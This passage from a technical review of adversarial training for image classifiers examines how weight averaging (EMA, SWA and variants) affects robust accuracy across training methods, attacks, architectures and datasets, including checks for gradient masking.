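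Jia and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.82 after testing six values with the full method. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increased clean accuracy from 80.40% to 83.44% but had little effect on robustness, with accuracy under AutoAttack staying between 48.23% and 49.22%.

LAW's other components are a random start, a penalty and Cutout. The random start moves each pixel up or down by half the limit. The penalty compares the network's outputs and internal features at the start and end of the attack step, and divides the squared differences by the squared distance between those two points. The penalty encourages the network to respond gradually to changes in the image.

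### How much the averaging adds

Both papers compare the full method with versions that lack some of its components. These ablations show what D-EMA and Auto-EMA add to single-step methods that already avoid collapse. All figures are measured under AutoAttack, using the best checkpoint for D-EMA and the final one for Auto-EMA.

| Other components | Average | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain |
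|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-guided start | D-EMA | 44.92% | 46.08% | 1.16 |
| Prior-guided start and penalty | D-EMA | 49.02% | 49.51% | 0.49 |
| LAW penalty | Auto-EMA | 48.05% | 48.80% | 0.75 |
| LAW penalty and Cutout | Auto-EMA | 48.63% | 49.22% | 0.59 |

In both methods, the penalty adds much more robustness than the averaging. In the prior-guided method, the penalty alone added 4.10 points to the prior-guided start, and D-EMA alone added 1.16. In LAW, the penalty added 5.68 points to the random start, and Auto-EMA then added 0.75. The evidence that selective averaging survives a collapse comes from the FGSM-RS runs, since these ablations do not test it. In those runs, the current weights still collapsed and only the average stayed robust.

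A plain EMA may do almost as well as Auto-EMA when training does not collapse. Jia and colleagues added each to FGSM-PGI, an earlier version of the prior-guided method. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.00% without averaging, 49.08% with a plain EMA and 49.56% with Auto-EMA.

The plain EMA could help little there because the learning rate fell to 0.001 for the last five epochs, which supply about 86% of an average with a decay rate of 0.999. Auto-EMA may do slightly better because the ratio also rises when a network fits its adversarial training images too closely. The rule could then reduce ordinary robust overfitting by leaving out some of the late weights. Confirming a difference of 0.48 points would require repeated runs.

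Averaging also affects comparisons between single-step and multi-step training. The full prior-guided method beat PGD training 49.51% to 48.93%, but only the single-step network used averaging. Without averaging, the lead shrinks from 0.58 points to 0.09.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. NuAT, the best single-step method they tested, also used averaging and reached 50.10%. It trained in 2,937 seconds, compared with 7,027 for PGD with averaging, so single-step training is still much faster.

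### Newer single-step methods

Pan and Yao's benchmark (April 2026) uses a plain EMA as standard for single-step training. It covers more than 20 methods, runs each three times, and selects checkpoints by their accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. It includes no single-step runs without averaging, so it cannot show how much the EMA contributes. It also omits D-EMA and Auto-EMA.

Even with weight averaging and early stopping, some single-step methods remain unreliable. FGSM-RS had a mean accuracy of 43.09% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, had a mean of 32.46% and a standard deviation of 25.27 points, so at least one of its three runs must have done very badly.

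Pan uses the EMA to reset the network's weights during training. After every epoch, the method measures the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. If accuracy falls more than eight points below its previous best, the method replaces the current weights with the EMA and continues training. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. SWAAT also copies the average back into the network, but after every epoch.

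Pan applied the resets to a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and the other two averaged 50.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%. This is close to the result of PGD training with weight averaging, and takes roughly half the computation.

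Only one of those four runs triggered resets, so the direct evidence that resets prevent collapse comes from a single random seed. That run finished at 50.61%. When Pan repeated it with a threshold of ten points, the first reset came one epoch later and the run finished at 7.94%. Resetting at epoch 18 regardless of validation accuracy gave 49.99%, which supports the idea that returning to the EMA rescues the run.

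The failure after a delay of one epoch is hard to reconcile with an EMA that resists collapse for many epochs. An average may still classify attacked images correctly when training can no longer safely resume from it. In plain FGSM training, resets failed altogether, and with no limit on their number, the method reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan also found a collapsed run that kept a high validation accuracy under ten-step PGD while its test robustness disappeared. The reset rule cannot detect this kind of collapse.

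## Gains under weak and strong attacks

PGD can also overestimate the robustness of a network after multi-step adversarial training. If averaging raises accuracy under PGD, the network may be more robust, or PGD may just be worse at finding adversarial examples for it. Attacks that use another loss, or no gradients, help to distinguish these cases. In most tests the gain from averaging persists under these attacks, but nearly all the evidence concerns the same $\ell_\infty$ bound used in training.

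### Five training methods with and without averaging

Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, trained a Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with five methods, with and without SWA, using three random seeds each. Averaging began after epoch 50, and the learning rate fell at epochs 60 and 90. They tested the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD, so the gains below are over an early-stopped network. They chose it using the test images, which probably makes all the results slightly too high.

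Two of the methods are plain PGD training and TRADES. The others are:

- **HAT**, which adds to TRADES a loss on images moved twice as far as the adversarial perturbation, so that the decision boundary does not end up needlessly far from the training images.
- **MART**, which trains on adversarial images and penalises changes in the prediction more heavily when the network is unsure of the clean image.
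- **ARoW**, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, which penalises those changes more heavily when the network is unsure of the adversarial image.

If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.4 on the attacked one, MART multiplies the penalty by 0.1 and ARoW multiplies it by 1.2, which is 2 × (1 − 0.4).

| Method | Change in clean accuracy | PGD-20, no SWA | PGD-20, SWA | AutoAttack, no SWA | AutoAttack, SWA | Change under AutoAttack |
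|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | +0.14 | 54.15% | 57.50% | 51.35% | 53.98% | +2.63 |
| TRADES | +0.38 | 56.06% | 56.79% | 53.16% | 54.31% | +1.15 |
| HAT | −0.55 | 56.41% | 56.81% | 53.38% | 54.63% | +1.25 |
| ARoW | −0.01 | 56.47% | 58.61% | 52.95% | 55.21% | +2.26 |
| MART | −6.28 | 55.67% | 56.04% | 50.95% | 48.94% | −2.01 |

Four of the five methods gained between 1.15 and 2.63 points under AutoAttack. Each gain is at least six times its standard error, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of that error.

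PGD-20 overstated the gain for plain PGD training, at 3.35 points, and understated it for TRADES (0.73) and HAT (0.40). It overstated the gain much more for Wang and Wang's EMA with a stepped learning rate.

Averaging also changed which method came first. Under AutoAttack, HAT led ARoW by 0.43 points without averaging, but ARoW led by 0.58 points with it. Yang and colleagues suggest that ARoW's changing penalty makes the checkpoints more varied, which would make their average a better ensemble. They did not measure that variety, and plain PGD training, which has no such penalty, gained even more from averaging.

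### The exception

Judged by PGD-20 alone, averaging helped MART slightly. AutoAttack shows a loss of two points, and clean accuracy fell from 84.69% to 78.41%.

The drop in clean accuracy is large enough to explain the whole drop in accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack changed the classification of 33.74% of all test images from right to wrong without averaging, and of 29.47% with averaging. However, the averaged network already misclassified more images before the attack.

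Weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small, is a likely cause. Yang and colleagues report that MART works poorly with SWA at their usual weight decay of 0.0005, so they lowered it to 0.0002 for their main comparison. The averaged MART network then reached 83.17% clean accuracy and 51.84% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result is 0.89 points above that of the unaveraged network in the table, but the two networks may have used different weight decays, so the difference does not establish that averaging helps MART either.

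The combination fails in some cases, but not on CIFAR-100. The paper's table of settings lists SWA and the higher weight decay for MART on that dataset, and the averaged network reached 29.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 28.66% for plain PGD training and 29.07% for TRADES.

The choice of checkpoint may also have contributed. Averaging began ten epochs before the first learning-rate cut, so the early averages consisted of weights that had not yet settled. If ten-step PGD overestimated the robustness of one of those averages, the selection rule would have kept it over a later one with better clean accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint with a stronger attack on held-out images would show whether this happened.

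### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are little use to an attacker even though harmful perturbations exist within the allowed perturbation size. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image, for example, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, but an attacker who tries random changes can still push pixels over a rounding threshold.

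Training can accidentally produce a milder form of masking. Gowal and colleagues saw this when they generated training attacks with a margin loss, which compares the correct logit with the highest incorrect one. Switching from cross-entropy to this loss raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 53.87% to 54.72% but lowered it under their strongest attacks from 50.80% to 48.79%. These networks did not use weight averaging. MART also has a margin term, but in the loss that updates the weights, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

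There are four common checks:

1. **Many more attack steps.** If accuracy keeps falling, the shorter attack had not finished its search.
2. **No limit on the perturbation.** The attacker can now turn the image into anything, so accuracy should fall to zero.
3. **Transferred examples.** The attacker computes adversarial examples on other networks and tries them on the target. An attacker with full access to the target should do at least as well, so if the transferred examples work better, the target's gradients are misleading.
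4. **Query-based attacks.** The same reasoning applies to an attack such as Square, which sees only the network's outputs.

Passing them makes masking less likely but does not rule it out.

### What the checks found on averaged networks

The checks on attack steps and unlimited perturbations showed no sign of gradient masking in SWAAT's smaller CIFAR-10 network, and Hwang and colleagues found much the same for their other CIFAR networks. Increasing the number of PGD steps from ten to 1,000 lowered those networks' accuracy by at most 0.97 points. On SVHN it lowered accuracy by 2.56 points, so ten steps were probably too few there.

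The unaveraged SVHN checkpoint that seemed to beat SWAAT under ten-step PGD had an accuracy of only 23.50% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so gradient masking may explain its unusually high PGD score. Choosing a checkpoint by its score under a weak attack can favour one on which that attack happens to work poorly.

Query-based attacks have found few additional adversarial examples on averaged networks trained with established methods. Rebuffi and colleagues ran the stages of AutoAttack in sequence on two averaged networks trained with CutMix. For the Wide ResNet-28-10, accuracy was 61.01% after the cross-entropy attack and 57.61% after PGD with a logit-based loss. FAB and Square then found no further adversarial examples. For the Wide ResNet-70-16, accuracy fell from 62.65% to 60.07% over the same stages and then stayed there. On this larger network, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack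 stopped changing after about 50 steps, even when the attack ran for 1,000.

Yang and colleagues instead ran each attack separately. The next table covers three weight-averaged Wide ResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10, including one trained with GAIRAT, the reweighting method that Wang and Wang also tested. The MART network uses the lower weight decay.

| Training | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, logit-based loss | FAB | Square |
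|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARoW | 56.37% | 55.17% | 56.69% | 63.50% |
| MART | 56.30% | 51.87% | 51.28% | 58.59% |
| GAIRAT | 63.14% | 46.48% | 49.35% | 55.19% |

GAIRAT shows clear gradient masking, because Square lowers its accuracy by almost eight points more than the cross-entropy attack does. Yang and colleagues also conclude that MART masks its gradients, but the evidence is weaker. Changing the attack's loss lowers MART's accuracy by 4.43 points, so cross-entropy is a poor choice of loss for attacking it, but Square is less effective than the cross-entropy attack. The MART figures are also inconsistent. AutoAttack includes FAB, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher than under FAB alone, yet the paper reports 51.84% under AutoAttack and 51.28% under FAB. The two figures may come from different runs.

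The table includes only averaged networks, so it cannot show whether averaging affects masking. The gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack in the on/off comparison gives a rough indication. Averaging narrowed this gap by 0.12 to 0.85 points for TRADES, HAT and ARoW, but widened it from 2.80 to 3.52 points for plain PGD training and from 4.72 to 7.10 for MART. Averaging may therefore make PGD less reliable when the training method already makes it less reliable, but it doesn't generally have this effect.

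There seems to be no published transfer test of a weight-averaged network. *TRS* (2021), a paper on ensembles, includes such a test because networks that obscure their gradients can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples generated on surrogate networks. Testing an averaged network this way would need no extra training, because unaveraged checkpoints from the same run could serve as surrogates.

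### Attacks outside the $\ell_\infty$ bound

AutoAttack changes how the attacker searches but leaves the set of allowed perturbations the same. Robustness to a different set has to be tested separately.

The best on/off evidence comes from Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*. They trained pre-activation ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against three kinds of perturbation together. The $\ell_1$ bound limits the sum of all pixel changes, here to 12, while the $\ell_2$ limit was 0.5 and the $\ell_\infty$ limit 0.03, or slightly under 8/255. Their "SWA" is an EMA that starts at epoch 60 of 100. They tested four ways of combining the attacks:

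| Strategy | Use of the three attacks in training | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | Average the loss over all three | 1.56 |
| MSD | Take the most harmful of the three at every attack step | 1.82 |
| MAX | Train on the strongest of the three finished attacks | 2.67 |
| SAT | Pick one at random | 3.39 |

Without averaging, accuracy under each attack swung widely from epoch to epoch, and averaging steadied it in all four cases. SAT gained the most. It chooses attacks at random, which adds noise to training, so its larger gain would make sense if averaging cancels noise. The gains are hard to compare with those reported elsewhere because the main text does not specify whether they refer to the worst of the three attacks or to their mean, and because the tests used 100-step attacks instead of AutoAttack.

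Averaging does not appear to extend robustness to kinds of perturbation left out of training. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on one kind of perturbation at a time, and say they used averaging for all the methods they compared. Their $\ell_1$-trained network had 0% accuracy under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Their $\ell_\infty$-trained network had 46.88% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, 53.91% under $\ell_2$ and 17.19% under $\ell_1$. These last three figures are rounded multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test on a single batch of 128 images, so they are only approximate.

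The Carlini–Wagner result for SWAAT is the closest to a with-and-without comparison on an attack unseen in training. Hwang and colleagues trained with an $\ell_\infty$ bound, while this attack uses $\ell_2$ perturbations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the attack rose by 3.80 points for the larger network and by about as much for the smaller one. On CIFAR-100, it rose by only 0.23 points for the smaller network and 0.72 for the larger, although clean accuracy rose by 3.91 and 2.07. The attack therefore caused the CIFAR-100 networks to misclassify more of the images they had classified correctly when trained with SWAAT than without it. Hard example mining may account for part of these results.

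Networks trained only against $\ell_2$ perturbations have done well with recipes that include averaging. A Wide ResNet-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues reached 74.50% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation bound of 128/255, compared with 69.24% for an earlier ResNet-50. In the $\ell_2$ leaderboard printed in *RobustBench* (2020), the four highest entries come from Gowal and colleagues or Rebuffi and colleagues. These results don't isolate the effect of averaging on $\ell_2$ training, because the recipes also change the network, the loss, the activation function and sometimes the data. Chen and colleagues also tested against $\ell_2$ attacks, but they combined averaging with distillation, so their results don't isolate its effect either.

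### Perturbations larger than those in training

Accuracy falls quickly when attacks exceed the perturbation limit used in training. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES at 8/255 had 49.42% accuracy under AutoAttack at that limit and 18.23% at 16/255. Training at 16/255 is not a simple remedy, because perturbations of that size can change what an image shows. In one of their examples, a perturbed frog looks partly like a deer but is still labelled "frog" in training.

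Their own method adjusts the training targets for such images and includes weight averaging. It reached 50.88% at 8/255 and 22.05% at 16/255. One ablation used the current network instead of the averaged one, but only to calculate how similar two images look. Under a strong gradient-based attack, accuracy fell by 0.65 points at 8/255 and rose by 0.17 at 16/255. Because the ablation changed only this secondary use of the average, it doesn't show how much averaging the final weights contributes.

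A gain at the perturbation limit used in training may not carry over to larger perturbations. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at 8/255, ARoW's lead over TRADES under AutoAttack was 1.85 points at 4/255, 1.24 at 8/255 and 0.54 at 12/255. PGD-20 also became less reliable as perturbations grew, overstating TRADES's accuracy relative to AutoAttack by 1.33 points at 4/255 and 3.95 at 12/255. These figures compare training methods, but the gain from averaging could shrink in the same way.

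Rebuffi and colleagues raised the perturbation limit to as much as 64/255 for an averaged network, and accuracy fell steadily as the limit increased. They took this as a sign that masked gradients were not weakening the attack. They did not plot an unaveraged network for comparison.

### Common corruptions

Common corruptions are changes to an image, such as noise, blur and snow, that are not designed to fool a particular network. The standard test set for them, CIFAR-10-C, contains 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Adversarial training itself can improve accuracy on these images, according to *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021).

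Changes to adversarial training can help further. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a penalty for making different predictions on augmented versions of the same image. The penalty cut the error on zoom-blurred images from 25.8% with standard training to 19.8%, although the augmentations did not include zoom blur. The paper also reports better accuracy under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks that were not used in training.

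No published study seems to compare results on corrupted images with and without weight averaging. A fair comparison would test the averaged and unaveraged weights from the same adversarial training run. If the baseline were an ordinarily trained network, gains from adversarial training alone would be mistaken for gains from averaging.

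## Gains across architectures and datasets

Most tests of averaging in adversarial training use residual networks on CIFAR-10, and there is much less evidence for other networks and datasets. Many of the best-known results come from training recipes that changed several things at once. Measuring what averaging contributes requires training and testing the same network with and without it, with everything else unchanged.

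### Comparisons that change only the averaging

The table lists comparisons of this kind for networks trained with multi-step attacks. For the residual networks, the gain is measured against the best unaveraged checkpoint. A dash means the results are single figures with no spread given.

| Network | Dataset | Attack | Gain (points) | Runs or spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +1.12 | – | Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues |
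| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | +1.32 | – | Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | +1.24 | – | Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | Strong suite | +1.51 | 10 without, best of 2 with | Gowal and colleagues |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 and unlabelled images | Strong suite | +0.73 | 10 without, best of 2 with | Gowal and colleagues |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | Strong suite | +0.78 | Best of 2 | Rebuffi and colleagues |
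| Wide ResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +2.63 | 3 | Yang and colleagues |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +1.15 | 3 | Yang and colleagues |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +1.85 | – | Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | +1.77 | – | Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | +2.01 | – | Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues |
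| Wide ResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +7.17 | – | Hu, Yin and colleagues |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | +6.35 | – | Hu, Yin and colleagues |
| Vision transformer, large | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, gradient-based part | +0.9 | Standard error up to 0.5 | Wang, Ding and colleagues |
| Vision transformer, large | CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, gradient-based part | 0.0 | Standard error up to 0.5 | Wang, Ding and colleagues |
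| Hybrid transformer, large | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, gradient-based part | −4.5 | Standard error up to 0.5 | Wang, Ding and colleagues |
| Hybrid transformer, large | CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, gradient-based part | −1.0 | Standard error up to 0.5 | Wang, Ding and colleagues |
| Vision transformer, base | ImageNet | AutoAttack, gradient-based part | +1.0 | Standard error about 0.2 | Wang, Ding and colleagues |
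| Vision transformer, large | ImageNet | AutoAttack, gradient-based part | +0.2 | Standard error about 0.2 | Wang, Ding and colleagues |
| Swin-S transformer | ImageNet | AutoAttack | +0.2 | 1,000 test images | Liu and colleagues |

Averaging helped every residual network in the table. The gains lie between 0.7 and 2.6 points, apart from the two results of Hu, Yin and colleagues. The training method still matters, since MART's robust accuracy fell with averaging in the main comparison by Yang and colleagues.

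The two very large gains mostly reflect weak baselines. Hu, Yin and colleagues report 45.62% for their unaveraged Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, while Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues reached 52.12% with the same architecture. With averaging, their results are much closer, at 52.79% and 53.97%. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100. Averaging seems to make up for a poor choice of checkpoint or schedule, so a study with a badly tuned baseline will report a large gain.

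Weight averaging improves robust accuracy by nearly the same number of percentage points on each dataset, so the relative gain is larger on harder datasets, where the starting accuracy is lower. For the Wide ResNet-34-10 of Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues, the relative gain was 3.5% on CIFAR-10, 6.2% on CIFAR-100 and 9.7% on TinyImageNet.

No published comparison seems to isolate the effect of averaging on SVHN or on the older VGG networks. For SVHN, the closest evidence comes from SWAAT and from full training recipes, both of which also change other things.

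### Rebuffi and colleagues on other networks and datasets

Rebuffi and colleagues used six residual architectures and four datasets. They varied the augmentation but used averaging in all of these runs, so the results don't isolate the effect of averaging. The next table shows what CutMix added to an averaged network under their strong suite of attacks.

| Network | Dataset | Cropping | CutMix | Gain |
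|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 52.52% | 54.80% | 2.28 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 55.13% | 58.09% | 2.96 |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | CIFAR-10 | 55.69% | 59.25% | 3.56 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 28.75% | 30.50% | 1.75 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 30.62% | 33.24% | 2.62 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | TinyImageNet | 21.83% | 23.83% | 2.00 |

These results are still indirect evidence about averaging. On the Wide ResNet-28-10, CutMix beat cropping only with averaging. If the other networks behave the same way, their gains from CutMix also depend on averaging. Confirming this would take CutMix runs without averaging on those networks, but the paper reports such runs only for the Wide ResNet-28-10.

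### Recipes that change several things

The best-known result with averaging comes from the full recipe of Gowal and colleagues. Their Wide ResNet-70-16 reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without extra data and 65.88% with it. The previous best results were 53.74% and 59.53%, respectively.

The recipe combined an EMA with TRADES, a much larger network and the SiLU activation function. Without extra data, it also used larger batches than the baseline. With extra data, it used a different selection of unlabelled images, gave those images more weight in each batch and switched to a cosine learning-rate schedule.

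Gowal and colleagues also measured most of these changes one at a time, starting from plain adversarial training of a Wide ResNet-28-10. The table shows the gain from each. The EMA figures use the recipe's decay rate of 0.995.

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With extra data |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| EMA | +1.30 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| Batches of 512 instead of 128 | +0.88 | – |
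| More weight on unlabelled images | – | +0.95 |
| New selection of unlabelled images | – | +0.71 |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 instead of 28-10 | +2.11 | +2.49 |

Without extra data, the first four gains add up to 3.89 points. The full recipe raised the Wide ResNet-34-20 from 52.91% to 56.82%, a gain of 3.91 points. A match this close is partly luck, because each figure could be off by a few tenths of a point, but it suggests that the gains are roughly additive. If so, averaging accounted for about a fifth of the improvement from the plain Wide ResNet-28-10 to the final network, or about a tenth with extra data.

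Even this estimate assumes that the changes don't interact. Averaging and CutMix clearly do, so averaging could contribute more to a recipe with strong augmentation than its separate gain suggests.

Gowal and colleagues also applied the recipe to other datasets. On SVHN, it raised a Wide ResNet-28-10 from 50.08% with early-stopped plain training to 56.83%. On CIFAR-100, their Wide ResNet-70-16 reached 30.03% under AutoAttack, compared with 18.95% for an earlier ResNet-18. The two CIFAR-100 models also differ in architecture, so this comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect of averaging.

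Small differences in training settings can affect robust accuracy more than averaging does. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that basic settings varied widely between earlier papers, and that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, several times the usual gain from averaging. Comparing two recipes from different papers therefore can't show what averaging does, even if only one of them uses it.

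RobustBench has the same problem, because it ranks finished networks and doesn't usually include the same network without averaging. Averaging is normal practice among its strong entries. Gowal et al. and Rebuffi et al. both set records with averaged networks, and Wang, Pang et al. later kept an EMA in their standard set-up.

### Vision transformers and ImageNet

On ImageNet, the evidence for averaging is weak. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used three-step PGD at 4/255 to train a Swin-S, a vision transformer that processes the image at several scales, and tested the effect of adding training techniques. Random augmentation, mixup and label smoothing together raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.7% to 55.4%, with mixup alone contributing 5.2 points. Adding an EMA of the weights raised it to 55.6%. The EMA also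 raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 57.9% to 58.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 76.9% to 76.6%.

They kept the EMA in their recommended recipe, arguing that it smooths fluctuations from training on small batches. But they tested on 1,000 images, so a gain of 0.2 points is two images. If the two networks' predictions differed on only 50 images, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The result is compatible with both no effect and a gain of a full point.

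Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained vision transformers and ConvNeXts (modernised convolutional networks). They report that an EMA with a decay rate of 0.9999 had little or no effect on robustness, but give no figures for this comparison.

Their other results show that the rest of the training mattered more than averaging. A small ConvNeXt reached 37.6% accuracy under AutoAttack when they trained it from random weights with basic augmentation. Starting from a network already trained on clean images raised this to 42.2%, adding heavy augmentation raised it to 47.5%, and then training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised it to 49.5%. They appear to have added EMA and label smoothing along with the heavy augmentation, so averaging may account for a small part of that step's 5.3-point gain. For a small vision transformer, the same step changed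 robust accuracy from 44.3% to 44.0%, so averaging can't have helped that network much unless something else in the step hurt it.

The learning-rate schedule may explain the missing effect. A decay rate of 0.9999 has a half-life of about 6,900 updates, which is 5.5 passes through ImageNet with batches of 1,024 images, for example. Singh and colleagues used a cosine schedule, so the learning rate would be below 3% of its peak throughout the last half-life of a 50-epoch run, and below 0.1% in a 300-epoch run. Averaging can do little at such rates, whatever the architecture.

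The clearest benefit on ImageNet came when Wang, Ding and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with TRADES, and an EMA added 3.6 points. But without averaging, TRADES had left that network 3.2 points behind plain adversarial training, so the EMA mainly made up for a run that had gone badly. This resembles the large gains over weak baselines on CIFAR-10.

The hybrid network lost performance with averaging on CIFAR-10. This is the worst result for averaging in the table, and its cause is unclear. The plain transformer gained slightly on the same dataset, so the problem is not common to all transformers.

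### Why the gain might depend on the architecture

In *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of architectures and training techniques, weight averaging raised the accuracy of a convolutional RegNetX from 19.6% to 24.2% under a gradient-based attack limited to 0.5/255. Averaging had a comparatively small effect on vision transformers and on MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. It also made the convolutional networks slightly less accurate on images with natural noise. The low accuracies under such a small perturbation suggest that the networks were not adversarially trained, so the pattern may not carry over to networks that were.

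The ConvNeXt results are also evidence against a simple division between convolution and attention, because ConvNeXts are convolutional and Singh and colleagues saw no more benefit from an EMA in them than in transformers. They trained both families from pre-trained weights, with heavy augmentation and a cosine schedule. Nearly all the clear gains come from experiments with small images and stepped schedules, so architecture, dataset and training recipe change together across this literature.

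The architectures also differ in normalisation. Most residual networks use batch normalisation, whose stored statistics need recalculating after the weights are averaged. Transformers and ConvNeXts use layer normalisation, which stores no statistics. Over three runs of ordinary training with a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, Morales-Brotons and colleagues measured a mean clean test accuracy of 66.03% without averaging and 67.56% with an EMA. Recalculating the statistics let the EMA use a longer memory and raised accuracy to 67.97%. Nobody seems to have isolated this effect in adversarial training. If it were large, averaging should work better with layer normalisation, but the ImageNet results suggest the opposite.

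The effect of the optimiser is also untested. The CIFAR studies mostly use SGD with momentum, while transformers usually need a method such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight. This changes how noise spreads across the weights, and therefore how much noise averaging can cancel. Testing this would require training the same network adversarially with each optimiser, with and without averaging.

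There is some evidence that the advantage of averaging shrinks as training continues. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes a method that trains a network to agree with an averaged teacher. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, the averaged network was much more robust than the unaveraged one, but the unaveraged network gradually improved and had almost caught up by the end. Both overfitted much less than a network trained with plain PGD, and the paper attributes this to the consistency penalty.

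This result seems to conflict with Rebuffi and colleagues' hypothesis that averaging helps more when checkpoints stay robust, because here the checkpoints kept improving while the gain from averaging shrank. The hypothesis and this result can both hold if averaging also requires checkpoints that differ.

The evidence on whether larger models gain more from averaging is mixed. Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues found gains 0.45 to 0.77 points larger for the Wide ResNet-34-10 than for the ResNet-18 on all three datasets. Wang and Wang's runs with a stepped schedule on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern, with a smaller difference. On ImageNet, however, the base transformer of Wang, Ding and colleagues gained 1.0 point and the large one only 0.2. Larger residual networks may have more robust overfitting for averaging to offset, while strong augmentation and a larger dataset leave less of it in the transformers.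 No study has varied only model size across a wide range, both with and without averaging. Gowal and colleagues came closest, with twelve Wide ResNets of different depths and widths, but they trained those without averaging.
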